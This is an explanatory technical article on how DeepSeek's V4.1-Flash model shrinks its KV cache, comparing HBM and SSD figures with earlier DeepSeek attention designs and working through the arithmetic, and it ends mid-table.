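# Memory and storage efficiency of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash models (September and October 2026)

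## What did DeepSeek shrink, and what is a KV cache?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a large language model that takes text and images as input and writes text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 10 September 2026 and put the trained model online for anyone to download. On 23 October, the hardware news site Tom's Hardware published *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*. Ferreira (2026) wrote in the headline that the model "uses only one-quarter of the HBM and one-eighth of SSD storage", though it still hallucinates. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is the fast and scarce memory attached to an AI chip. An SSD, or solid-state drive, is the kind of storage found in most laptops.

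DeepSeek shrank the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that a language model keeps about text it has already processed, so that it need not compute them again. This doesn't mean the model runs on a quarter of the hardware, because V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as the model it replaced, and all of them have to be stored.

### Tokens, layers, keys and values

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole common words and otherwise fragments of words. The context is the user's prompt plus whatever the model has written in reply so far. V4.1-Flash accepts contexts of up to one million tokens, the same limit as the previous generation, V4. *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026) quoted the company promising "one million words" for V4, but the limit is in tokens, so the number of English words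 is somewhat lower, though still enough for several long novels. Images also use up context. The model converts each one into at most 1,024 token positions, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a deployment guide from the developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models.

The model is a stack of 40 layers. Each token enters at the bottom as a vector, a list of 5,120 numbers, and every layer revises that vector a little. At the top, the model uses the last token's vector to predict the next token. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately, and an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The KV cache stores what attention needs from those earlier tokens.

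In the textbook version of attention, the layer computes three further vectors for each token *i*: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It multiplies the query of token *i* with the key of each token up to and including *i*, which gives one score per token, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

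Here *d* is the length of a key. Suppose the model is reading a program and reaches a variable name on line 900. If the query there matches the keys on line 12, where the programmer defined the variable, the values from line 12 get most of the weight. The vector on line 900 then includes information from line 12 about the variable.

The sums in this formula don't include later tokens, so later tokens can't change an earlier token's key or value. The model can therefore compute both once and keep them. It discards old queries because it doesn't need them again. The KV cache is the stored keys and values for every earlier token in every layer. Without it, the model would have to run the first 10,000 tokens of a conversation through every layer again to produce the 10,001st, and repeat that work for the 10,002nd.

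The price is memory. Each new token adds a key and a value in each layer, so the cache grows in proportion to the context. Some arithmetic gives the scale. Take a plain textbook model with the depth and width of V4.1-Flash, storing each number in two bytes:

$$2 \times 40 \text{ layers} \times 5{,}120 \text{ numbers} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 819{,}200 \text{ bytes per token}$$

The leading 2 stands for one key plus one value. At a million tokens, the cache comes to roughly 820 GB for one conversation. Nobody would serve a model with a cache that large, and designers have been reducing the figure for years. In V4.1-Flash, the part of the cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token.

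DeepSeek's recent models use two kinds of attention. Sliding-window attention (SWA) covers only the last 128 tokens, so its cache, the SWA KV, stops growing early in a conversation. Global attention covers the whole context, and its cache, the global KV, has two components. The main KV holds the entries that attention reads. The indexer K holds much smaller keys, which the model uses to score the main entries and pick the best 512 for the current token. Every layer of V4.1-Flash has sliding-window attention, and all but the first two also have global attention.

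### Prefill, decode and experts

A model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. Prefill processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can run thousands of them through the layers together, and by the end the cache holds the prompt's entries. Decode then writes the answer one token at a time. Each step reads from the cache and adds one more token's entries to it.

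Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, while decode does little arithmetic per step and spends much of its time fetching data from memory. DeepSeek therefore runs them on separate groups of machines, which it can expand independently. The cache that prefill builds must cross a network before decode can start, so a larger cache takes longer to send and also takes up more space.

V4.1-Flash is also a mixture-of-experts model, which means that the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In V4.1-Flash, the router picks six of 384 experts in each layer, and a seventh, shared expert processes every token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), puts the count for the model's backbone at 552 billion. The model uses only 16 billion of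 these, called its active parameters, for each token in decode. It uses 8 billion in prefill because most prompt tokens pass through only the first half of the layers. DeepSeek separately counts another 196 billion parameters in a set of lookup tables named Engram.

The number of active parameters indicates how much arithmetic each token requires, but it is a poor guide to how much memory the model needs, because the next token may need any of the experts and the operator has to keep them all readily available.

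Parameter counts don't indicate the size of the KV cache either. Experts are in the feed-forward part of the layer, which stores nothing from one token to the next, so adding experts doesn't enlarge the cache. In its release note for V4, DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4-Flash, the smaller model of that generation, had 284 billion parameters, with 13 billion active. Its successor has almost twice as many parameters but a quarter of the cache. These figures don't conflict because they describe different parts of the system.

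### HBM, host memory and SSD

A KV cache can sit in three places. The fastest and smallest is HBM, memory chips stacked right beside the processor. A cache has to be there for the processor to read it at full speed during decode. vLLM lists 141 GB of HBM on Nvidia's H200 and 288 GB on AMD's MI355X. The model's weights (the parameters as stored) go into this memory first. V4.1-Flash's weights take up about 511 GB on disk, more than either chip can hold, so an operator spreads them over several chips. The caches of the requests in progress go into the remaining space, which limits how many users the machines can serve at once.

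Host memory is the ordinary working memory of the server that houses the AI chips. It is usually larger than the chips' own memory, but the chips reach it more slowly. SSDs are slower still, but they are larger and cheaper, and can easily hold data for days.

When an answer is finished, its HBM space goes to another user, but saving the KV cache to disk is useful because the same text often comes back. A user may return to a long document after lunch, or thousands of users of one app may send the same page of instructions ahead of their questions. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same text need the same cache for that shared beginning. A service that has saved the cache can load it and skip the prefill for that part, which engineers call a cache hit. The shared text must start at the beginning of both requests.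 If someone changes one word in the first line of a document, the keys and values for everything after it may change, and the saved cache is useless from that word on.

DeepSeek has offered this kind of context caching to its customers since August 2024. For V4.1-Flash, the HBM holds the contexts currently in use, and the persistent store keeps all users' global KV for at least 72 hours.

Agents make heavy use of that store. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to open a file, run a test or search the web. The model stops at each tool call, and when the result comes back, the program sends a new request containing the entire history so far, with the new result at the end. According to Franzen's (2026) VentureBeat article on the launch, the code repository, tool definitions, system instructions and conversation keep recurring in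 these requests.

Suppose an agent makes 50 requests during a task. The first has 20,000 tokens, and each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before, so the last has 118,000. The agent sends 3.45 million tokens in total, but only 118,000 of them are new. The rest, almost 97% of the input, is text that the service has already processed.

Those numbers are invented, but real traffic is similar. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published figures from live service of V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the average input as 98,440 tokens, with 97.20% served from cache. An average request therefore contained about 2,800 new tokens and 95,700 cached ones. The article's throughput figures give the same share of new tokens, 2.8%, since at full load each chip took in 929,600 input tokens per second including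 cache hits and 26,030 excluding them.

Without a cache, the service would have to do about 35 times as much prefill, but using one means storing all the old context, finding it again and moving it to the right chip before the first word of the answer can appear. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* presents this extra work as the motive for the whole design. Earlier DeepSeek models had already reduced the computation for long contexts by having attention read only selected entries, which made storing and moving the cache more prominent bottlenecks. The cache also matters commercially, because DeepSeek charges customers for cached input and says those charges often make up a large share of what an agent costs.

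### A quarter and an eighth of what?

The two fractions come from DeepSeek, but Tom's Hardware reported them without some of their qualifications. In its launch announcement of 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that the model's KV cache needs a quarter of the HBM and an eighth of the SSD storage "compared with the previous generation". The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* is more exact, specifying the part of the cache that each fraction describes and the model used for comparison.

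| Wording | One-quarter | One-eighth | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira, headline, 23 October | the HBM | SSD storage | not stated |
| DeepSeek, announcement, 10 September | HBM for the KV cache | SSD storage for the KV cache | "the previous generation" |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, abstract | global KV, in HBM | persistent KV, on SSD or in host memory | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

Of the headline's changes, dropping the words "KV cache" alters the meaning most. A single request's cache is much smaller than the model. At 890 bytes per token, a prompt of the maximum length (1,048,576 tokens) needs about 0.93 GB of global KV, while the weights take up 511 GB. Even if the cache were still four times as large, it would be less than 4 GB. Someone who runs V4.1-Flash alone on their own machines will hardly notice the saving, but a company with many simultaneous users will, because many requests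 can share one copy of the weights while each needs its own cache.

According to the abstract, the baseline is V4-Flash. "The previous generation" alone could also have meant V4-Pro, the other, much larger V4 model. Neither the announcement nor the abstract compares the cache with that of a rival company's model, so neither supports reading the headline as a quarter of what OpenAI's or Google's models use.

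DeepSeek distinguishes between runtime KV, which shrank to a quarter of its earlier size, and persistent KV, which shrank to an eighth. Runtime KV is what a request needs while the service is working on it, and it is limited by HBM capacity. Persistent KV is what the service keeps afterwards for later requests with the same beginning, and it is limited by SSD and host memory capacity. It makes no sense to add or multiply the two fractions. Both stores contain global KV, which shrank to a quarter in each. Persistent KV fell by a further half because DeepSeek stopped saving the sliding-window part to it.

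The abstract qualifies both fractions with "roughly", and they hold for contexts of equal length. If cheaper caching leads customers to send longer contexts, the total stored cache could well grow.

The one-quarter figure is also more accurate for long contexts than for short ones. Only the global KV cache shrank by a factor of four. A request in progress also needs a sliding-window cache, whose design DeepSeek left largely unchanged. That cache has a fixed size, so after a hundred thousand tokens it is a negligible part of the total, and the total is about a quarter of what it was. In a chat of a few hundred tokens it takes up a much larger share, so the saving must be smaller. This matters little, because short chats use little memory anyway.

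The one-eighth figure depends on how an operator runs the model. The operator chooses what to write to disk and how long to keep it, and DeepSeek describes the last step of this saving as a deployment optimization. Someone who downloads the weights and saves no caches between requests has no persistent KV to shrink.

### Which model, and when

Ferreira's article came out six days after a DeepSeek release, but the memory savings are more than five weeks older than that release.

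DeepSeek launched V4 on 24 April 2026 as "DeepSeek-V4 Preview", in Pro and Flash versions. V4-Pro had its general release on 13 August. V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September with the new cache design, and its announcement gave both fractions. DeepSeek did not call this release a preview, and TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026) describes it as a formal release, based on a notice to customers who use the model through DeepSeek's programming interface (API). DeepSeek retired V4-Flash, the baseline for the comparison, on the day V4.1-Flash launched, and for now sends requests for the old model to the new one.

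DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash-1017 on 17 October. In the release note, DeepSeek (2026) promised better benchmark results, faster task completion and shorter outputs, but did not mention the KV cache, HBM or SSDs. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls it an update of the existing model, and TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) adds that it does not start a separate model family. The headline could not have meant another preview from that month, because 1017 is the only October entry in DeepSeek's own list of releases, which runs to 13 November.

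According to the vLLM developers, the October update did not change the size of the cache. The October version has the same architecture and configuration file as the September one, and only the values of the weights differ. The size of the cache depends on the number of layers that store entries, the length of those entries and the number format, and retraining the weights changes none of these. The vLLM developers have measured only the September version, but they state that the two have identical memory footprints, so the figures of a quarter and an eighth apply to both.

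## How much cache did the previous model need?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed about 3.5 KB of global KV for each token of context (1 KB is 1,000 bytes here), or about 3.7 GB for a prompt of the maximum length. This was already small. DeepSeek's first large model, from 2023, needed 389 KB per token, more than a hundred times as much. V4.1-Flash needs a quarter of what V4-Flash did.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* names three factors that determine the size of a cache, and they multiply:

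$$\text{bytes per token} = \text{layers that keep their own entries} \times \frac{\text{bytes per entry}}{\text{tokens per entry}}$$

An entry is the unit a layer stores, which in standard attention is one token's keys and values. A designer can shrink the cache by making entries smaller, merging several tokens into one entry, or building some layers that need no entries of their own. Halving the entry size and merging tokens in pairs would together reduce the cache to a quarter of its size. If a model has several kinds of layer, the formula applies to each kind separately, and the total is the sum of the results.

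### Grouped-query attention in the first model

The attention formula given earlier describes a single head. Real models run many heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own query, so one head can locate the definition of a variable while another locates an open bracket. In the textbook version, multi-head attention, each head also has its own key and value, and the cache has to hold them all. Meta's Llama-2-13B uses this version. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) lists it with 40 layers, each with 40 heads of 128 values, which comes to 0.82 MB per token. This equals the earlier estimate for a textbook model with the shape of V4.1-Flash because the depth and width are the same.

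Grouped-query attention (GQA) divides the heads into groups, and the heads in each group share one key and one value. Each head still has its own query, so heads in the same group can attend to different tokens. Llama-3-70B, for example, has 64 query heads but eight pairs of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size that multi-head attention would require.

DeepSeek used GQA in its first 67-billion-parameter model, released in November 2023. LLM Reference's *DeepSeek 67B Chat* gives the depth as 95 layers. With eight key-value heads of 128 values, the cache comes to:

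$$95 \text{ layers} \times 8 \text{ heads} \times 128 \text{ values} \times 2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 389{,}120 \text{ bytes per token}$$

The first 2 stands for key and value, and the second is the number of bytes per value in BF16, a common number format. Dividing the result by 890 bytes gives 437.2, which matches the 437-fold reduction since "DeepSeek-V1" that DeepSeek reports. V4.1-Flash stores most of its cache at about four bits per value, while the old model used sixteen, so a factor of somewhat less than four comes from lower precision and the rest from storing fewer values.

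The previous model's cache was large for each token, but this was practical because the model accepted only about 4,000 tokens. A full cache took up 1.6 GB. At V4.1-Flash's limit of 1,048,576 tokens, the same design would need 408 GB for one conversation.

Multi-query attention shares even more, giving every head in a layer the same key and value. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) reports that both kinds of sharing make the model perform worse, because they remove parameters that it would otherwise use to produce different keys and values. DeepSeek used a different method in its second generation.

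### Multi-head latent attention in V2 and V3

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with V2 in 2024. Each head keeps its own keys and values, but the cache doesn't hold them. It holds a short summary from which the layer could compute them. For token *t*, with vector *h*, and head *i*:

$$c_t = W^{D} h_t, \qquad k_{t,i} = W^{K}_i c_t, \qquad v_{t,i} = W^{V}_i c_t$$

The matrix *W*<sup>D</sup> compresses the token's vector into a latent vector *c* of 512 values, and the other two matrices expand *c* into a key and a value for each head. Training adjusts all three matrices together, so the latent vector comes to hold the information the heads use.

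At first sight this only exchanges memory for work, because the layer would have to expand every old token again at each step. A little algebra avoids that:

$$q_i \cdot (W^{K}_i c_t) = \big((W^{K}_i)^{\top} q_i\big) \cdot c_t$$

The layer transforms the query once and compares it directly with the stored latent vectors. For the values, it averages the latent vectors first and expands only the average. All the heads can therefore use the same 512 numbers, though each has its own matrices.

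These models mark word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If the layer rotated the expanded keys, the shortcut would fail, because there would be a different rotation between the query and the latent vector for every token. DeepSeek therefore put position into a separate key of 64 values, shared by all heads. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) specifies that only the latent vector and this small key go into the cache.

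That makes 576 values per token in each layer. V2 has 60 layers, so at two bytes per value it needs 69,120 bytes of cache per token. V3 has one more layer and needs 70,272. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with two models that use GQA. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B needs 327,680 bytes per token, and Meta's Llama-3.1 405B needs 516,096.

Most of the fall from 389 KB to 69 KB came from smaller entries. An entry took up 4,096 bytes per layer in the 67B model and takes up 1,152 in V2, a reduction by a factor of 3.6. The remaining factor of 1.6 came from V2 having 60 layers instead of 95, which is unrelated to MLA. Comparing only the entries understates how much MLA saves, because V2 has 128 heads per layer. With multi-head attention and 128 values per head, it would have to store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times as many as it does.

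### Sparse attention in V3.2

By this point each cache entry was small, but attention still had to read all the entries. Each token attends to every token before it, so the work for a context of *L* tokens grows with the square of *L*. To reduce this work, DeepSeek released DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) experimentally in September 2025 and then used it in V3.2. DSA was the only change to the architecture.

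DSA puts a cheap search in front of the main attention. A small component, the lightning indexer, gives each earlier token *s* a score for the current token *t*:

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q^{I}_{t,j} \cdot k^{I}_{s})$$

This is a simplified form of attention with its own small queries and keys. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the weights *w* set how much each of the indexer's heads counts. The layer then picks the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs the main attention only on their entries. DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to match the distribution of full attention's weights. It then turned on token selection and trained everything together on another 944 billion tokens.

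According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the main attention's computation now grows with *L* times 2,048 instead of *L* squared. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens. Each score takes little computation, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the indexer does this in every layer, and that at long contexts the total becomes a significant part of the attention computation.

None of this shrinks the cache. *HISA* (2026) describes a design in which the cache still stores a latent entry for every token, and the selection only determines which entries the layer reads. The layer can't discard the rest, because the selection changes with every new token. An agent may ignore a configuration file for 50,000 tokens until an error message makes one line of it important. If the entries for that line were gone, the model would have to process the text again or do without it. Singh finds that methods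 that select entries at read time save bandwidth but offer "no capacity relief".

The cache grew because the indexer needs a key of 128 values per token in each layer. This example uses V3.2 with a context of 131,072 tokens and a cache stored mostly in FP8, which uses one byte per value. Each token's main entry takes up 656 bytes per layer and its indexer key takes up 132, including the scale factors that the format requires.

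| V3.2 at 131,072 tokens, 61 layers | Without the indexer | With the indexer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored in the cache | 5.2 GB | 6.3 GB |
| Read to generate one token | 5.2 GB | 1.1 GB |

So decoding reads about a fifth as much data, but the cache needs a fifth more storage. Almost all of the 1.1 GB that decoding still reads is indexer keys, and the 2,048 selected entries account for only 0.08 GB.

The cache also has to be moved. When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the whole 6.3 GB has to cross the network, because nobody knows yet which entries the answer will need. Over a link that carries 50 GB per second, the speed Zhao and colleagues assume in their estimates, the transfer takes at least an eighth of a second. A service that saves the cache for later also has to write all of it to disk and read it back. Making attention sparser, for example by selecting 512 tokens instead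 of 2,048, would change none of these figures.

### Compressed attention in V4

V4 was the first DeepSeek generation to shrink the cache by having each entry cover more tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that do this, one with far more tokens per entry than the other.

Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) stores one entry for every four tokens. The layer computes a provisional entry *C* of 512 values for each token, together with a list *S* of 512 weights, and adds up the entries in a block:

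$$C^{\text{comp}} = \sum_{j \in \text{block}} S_j \odot C_j$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the layer multiplies the two lists position by position. For each of the 512 positions, the weights across the block add up to one. The weights depend on the content of the tokens, so the first number in the merged entry may come mostly from one token and the hundredth mostly from another. CSA blocks also overlap. Each entry draws on eight tokens, its own four and the four before them, but a new entry starts only every four tokens, so the sequence still shrinks to a quarter of its length.

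CSA then applies the sparse selection from V3.2 to the merged entries. It compresses the indexer keys at the same rate, scores them, and selects 512 entries. At a million tokens, it selects them from about 262,000.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) stores one entry for each block of 128 tokens, and the blocks don't overlap. A million tokens produce only 8,192 entries, few enough for the layer to attend to all of them, so HCA needs no indexer and stores no indexer keys. Most of V4's layers alternate between CSA, which keeps a fairly detailed version of the context, and HCA, which keeps a very coarse one.

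A token can't attend to a compressed entry that contains later tokens, so it can't use the entry for its own block until the block is complete. In an HCA layer, the first 127 tokens of a prompt would have no entries to read. DeepSeek therefore gave every layer a sliding window, called the SWA KV, which keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed. The window also helps because recent words tend to matter most for predicting the next one.

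V4 also made the entries a little smaller. The same 512 numbers serve as both key and value, and 64 of them encode position, instead of an additional 64. Because each entry serves both purposes, the rotation that marks position also ends up in the values, and therefore in the output of attention. The vLLM developers explain that rotating the output back by the current token's position corrects this, leaving only the distance between the tokens.

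### Reconstructing V4-Flash's 3.5 KB

V4-Flash has 43 layers. The first two have only a sliding window, and the other 41 alternate between CSA and HCA, starting and ending with CSA. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash 架构深度拆解* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis, reports 21 CSA layers and 20 HCA layers in the model's configuration file.

A main entry has 512 values. V4 stores the 64 that carry position in BF16, taking 128 bytes, and the other 448 in FP8, taking 448 bytes. FP8 covers only a narrow range of magnitudes, so groups of values share a scale factor. The blog post *ds v4* counts seven bytes of scale factors and one byte of padding, which brings the entry to 584 bytes. An indexer key has 128 values in FP4, at half a byte each. Adding one byte of scale for every 32 values, as the MXFP4 standard requires, brings the key to 68 bytes.

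$$\text{CSA: } 21 \times \frac{584 + 68}{4} = 3{,}423 \qquad \text{HCA: } 20 \times \frac{584}{128} \approx 91$$

The previous model needed a total of 3,514 bytes of cache per token, 3.95 times the 890 bytes of V4.1-Flash. Without the scale factors and padding, the total would be 3,450 bytes and the ratio 3.88. In both cases, it is fair to say that V4.1-Flash needs "roughly a quarter" of the previous model's cache.

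DeepSeek's comparison of V4 with V3.2 provides an independent check on this figure. At a million tokens, DeepSeek reported that V4-Flash needs 7% of V3.2's cache and V4-Pro needs 10%. V3.2 in FP8 needs 61 × (656 + 132) = 48,068 bytes per token, and V4-Flash's 3,514 bytes are 7.3% of that. V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers, so the same method gives 5,031 bytes, or 10.5%. Both results are close to the reported percentages. If DeepSeek had measured V3.2 in BF16, which needs 85,888 bytes per token, V4-Flash would come to only 4%.

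If the baseline were V4-Pro instead of V4-Flash, the cache of V4.1-Flash would be about 18% as large.

The 3.5 KB doesn't include the fixed-size sliding-window cache. If that cache's entries are also 584 bytes each, it needs 43 × 128 × 584 bytes, or about 3.2 MB, per request. The global KV reaches that size at around 900 tokens, and at 100,000 tokens it is more than a hundred times as large.

| Model | Method | Layers with entries | Tokens per entry | Bytes per entry | Bytes per token | Source of the saving |
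|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67B (2023) | GQA | 95 | 1 | 4,096 | 389,120 | entry size |
| V2 (2024) | MLA | 60 | 1 | 1,152 | 69,120 | entry size, number of layers |
| V3 (2024) | MLA | 61 | 1 | 1,152 | 70,272 | none |
| V3.2 (2025), FP8 | MLA with DSA | 61 | 1 | 788 | 48,068 | entry size, through FP8 only |
| V4-Flash (2026) | CSA and HCA | 21 and 20 | 4 and 128 | 652 and 584 | 3,514 | mainly tokens per entry |

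V4-Flash stores fewer cache entries per token than V3.2 mainly because it merges tokens. V3.2 stores 61 entries for each token, one per layer, while V4-Flash stores 21/4 + 20/128, or about 5.4. Having 18 fewer layers than V3.2 also contributes to the drop, but without merging, V4-Flash would still store 41 entries per token.

The HCA layers account for less than 3% of V4-Flash's global KV, so compressing them further would have saved almost nothing. The rest belongs to the 21 CSA layers, each of which computes and stores its own main entries and indexer keys for the same text. V4 did little to reduce this duplication. CSA2, CSA's successor in V4.1-Flash, makes its largest saving by letting layers share entries.

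## How does the model read a prompt with half of its layers?

V4.1-Flash runs most of a prompt through only the first 20 of its 40 layers. The other 20 layers still need global KV for the whole prompt, which the model derives from the output of the first 20. DeepSeek calls this design the Causal Encoder-Decoder (CED). It nearly halves the computation in prefill, but by itself it doesn't shrink the cache.

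An ordinary model can't stop halfway through its layers when it reads a prompt. Each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layer below, so to fill the top layer's cache, the model has to run every prompt token through all the layers beneath it. The prompt is already written, so the model only needs to predict the token that follows it. The tokens before the last one go through the upper layers only so that the model can compute their keys and values there.

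### Keys and values from the middle of the stack

DeepSeek calls the first 20 layers the encoder and the last 20 the decoder. The names come from an older kind of language model, in which an encoder processed the input and a separate decoder wrote the output. Tokens in those encoders could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, so adding a token at the end changed the vectors of all the others. CED's encoder is causal, like DeepSeek's previous models, meaning that no token attends to later ones. During decode, every new token passes through the encoder and then the decoder, so the names don't match the two phases of a request.

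*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives this formula for the decoder's global KV:

$$C_l = H_{L/2}\,W_l^{KV}, \qquad Z_l = H_{L/2}\,W_l^{Z}, \qquad l > \frac{L}{2}$$

*L* is the number of layers, 40, and *l* is the number of a decoder layer, from 21 to 40. *H*<sub>L/2</sub> is the output of layer 20, a table with one row of 5,120 numbers for each token. Each layer *l* has its own two matrices *W* of learned parameters. *C*<sub>l</sub> contains the KV entries, 512 values per token. *Z*<sub>l</sub> contains the weights for merging the entries of neighbouring tokens, as V4 already did. In V4.1-Flash's decoder, each entry covers a single token, so no entries are merged.

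The right-hand side contains no output from any decoder layer, so a token's entry for a decoder layer can be computed as soon as the token leaves the encoder. This takes one multiplication by a matrix with 5,120 × 512, or about 2.6 million, parameters. Running the token through a whole layer would use about 400 million.

For sliding-window attention, each decoder layer still computes keys and values from its own current vectors, as usual. Generating the first token of the answer requires the keys and values in each layer's window, so DeepSeek also runs the last 128 prompt tokens through the decoder to rebuild them approximately.

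For a prompt of 100,000 tokens with nothing in the cache, the work goes as follows:

1. All 100,000 tokens pass through the 20 encoder layers, which fill their own caches on the way.
2. The model projects the 100,000 output vectors into global KV for the decoder.
3. The last 128 tokens continue through the 20 decoder layers. This fills the windows and yields the first token of the answer.

The other 99,872 tokens never enter the decoder.

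### The prefill arithmetic

Count one token passing through one layer as one unit of work. An ordinary model with *L* layers needs *NL* units for a prompt of *N* tokens. CED needs *NL*/2 for the encoder, plus the window length times *L*/2 for the tail that goes through the decoder. As a share of the ordinary cost, this is:

$$\frac{N \cdot L/2 + n_{\text{win}} \cdot L/2}{N \cdot L} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{win}}}{N}\right)$$

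With *N* = 100,000, *L* = 40 and a window of 128, the ordinary model needs 4,000,000 units. CED needs 2,000,000 + 2,560 = 2,002,560, or 50.06% as many. The share is 56% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and there is no saving for prompts of 128 tokens or fewer. DeepSeek describes this as a reduction from O(*NL*) to about O(*NL*/2). Big-O notation ignores constant factors, so both expressions describe the same rate of growth, but DeepSeek means that the work halves when the prompt is much longer than the window.

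*N* counts only tokens missing from the cache. An average request in the Ascend traffic described earlier had about 98,000 input tokens, of which 2,800 were new. CED cuts the work for those 2,800 to 52% and doesn't affect the rest, which the service doesn't recompute. The design therefore helps most when a cache lookup fails or a user sends a long document for the first time.

The split also explains why V4.1-Flash has two figures for active parameters. An expert consists of three matrices of 5,120 × 2,304 numbers, or 35.4 million parameters. Each token uses seven experts per layer:

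$$7 \times 35.4 \text{ million} \times 20 \text{ layers} \approx 5.0 \text{ billion}, \qquad 7 \times 35.4 \text{ million} \times 40 \text{ layers} \approx 9.9 \text{ billion}$$

Attention and the smaller components make up the rest of the 8 billion in prefill and the 16 billion in decode. Decode needs all 40 layers because the model predicts from the output of the last one. In its announcement, DeepSeek shortened these figures to 8 billion "for input" and 16 billion "for output", which is accurate except for the last 128 tokens of the input.

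V4-Flash used 13 billion parameters for every token, in both the prompt and the answer. Judged by the number of parameters used, its successor does about 38% less arithmetic per prompt token and 23% more per generated token. This tradeoff suits agents, which read far more than they write. However, operators still have to keep the decoder's weights on the prefill machines, because they are used to process the end of each prompt.

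### Is the split 20 and 20, or 21 and 19?

DeepSeek and the vLLM developers both describe the model as having 20 encoder layers and 20 decoder layers. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) instead lists 21 encoder layers and 19 decoder layers for the same model.

Both descriptions fit the same weights. They differ over the twenty-first layer, which software calls layer 20 because it counts from zero. By DeepSeek's definition it is the first decoder layer, since its global KV comes from the encoder's output. It is also the only decoder layer that makes global KV, which the other 19 reuse. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports that SGLang, another open-source program for serving language models, runs layers 0 to 20 on all prompt tokens and layers 21 to 39 on at most the last 128.

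CED requires only the KV projection of that middle layer for the whole prompt, but SGLang runs the entire layer, including its attention and experts. Leng and colleagues tested in SGLang and counted the layers accordingly. For the small models they trained themselves, they used DeepSeek's convention, in which layers 0 to 5 are the encoder and layer 6, which makes the decoder's global KV, belongs to the decoder.

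The extra layer adds a little work. With SGLang's split, the prompt of 100,000 tokens needs 2,102,432 units of work, or 52.6% of the ordinary amount. Skipping the decoder can then reduce the work by a factor of at most 40/21, about 1.9.

Measured gains are lower. Leng and colleagues timed V4.1-Flash on eight H200 chips, once with the whole prompt going through the decoder and once with only the last 128 tokens. The middle column shows the speedup predicted for SGLang's split by counting layers.

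| Prompt length (tokens) | Speedup from counting layers | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.55 | 1.32 |
| 2,048 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| 4,096 | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 16,384 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| 65,536 | 1.90 | 1.75 |

Some of the gap is probably fixed overhead. The formula that Leng and colleagues fitted to prefill times includes a part that doesn't depend on prompt length, and skipping layers for most tokens would hardly reduce it. Fixed overhead would also explain why the measured speedup keeps rising after the layer count has levelled off. The speedup also depends on the hardware. With batches of eight prompts of about 8,000 tokens, LMSYS measured a speedup of 1.56 times on eight H200 chips but only 1.37 times on four of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Skipping layers therefore saves nearly half of the computation, but closer to a third of the time at common prompt lengths.

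### What CED takes from YOCO

DeepSeek credits the idea to YOCO, a design from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Cache Once*, split a model into two halves and let the upper half read keys and values made from the lower half's output:

$$\hat{K} = \mathrm{LN}(X^{L/2})\,W_K, \qquad \hat{V} = \mathrm{LN}(X^{L/2})\,W_V$$

*X*<sup>L/2</sup> is the output of the lower half, and LN rescales it to a standard size. The matrices have no index *l* because YOCO has only one pair. All the upper layers use the same keys and values, but each computes its own queries.

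In YOCO, the layers in the lower half use only a sliding window or a fixed-size summary of the context, so their cache doesn't grow with the prompt and they need very little compute for long texts. At 512,000 tokens, Sun and colleagues cut prefill from 180 seconds in an ordinary model to less than six. Skipping half of the layers could account for only a factor of two. Most of the rest comes from replacing full attention in the lower half, because the compute for full attention grows with the square of the context length. CED should give V4.1-Flash a smaller gain, because the model's predecessor had already replaced full attention with sparse attention.

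CED keeps YOCO's central step, making the upper half's global KV from the lower half's output. It differs in four ways:

| | YOCO | CED as DeepSeek defines it | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global attention in the lower half | none | yes | in 18 of 20 layers |
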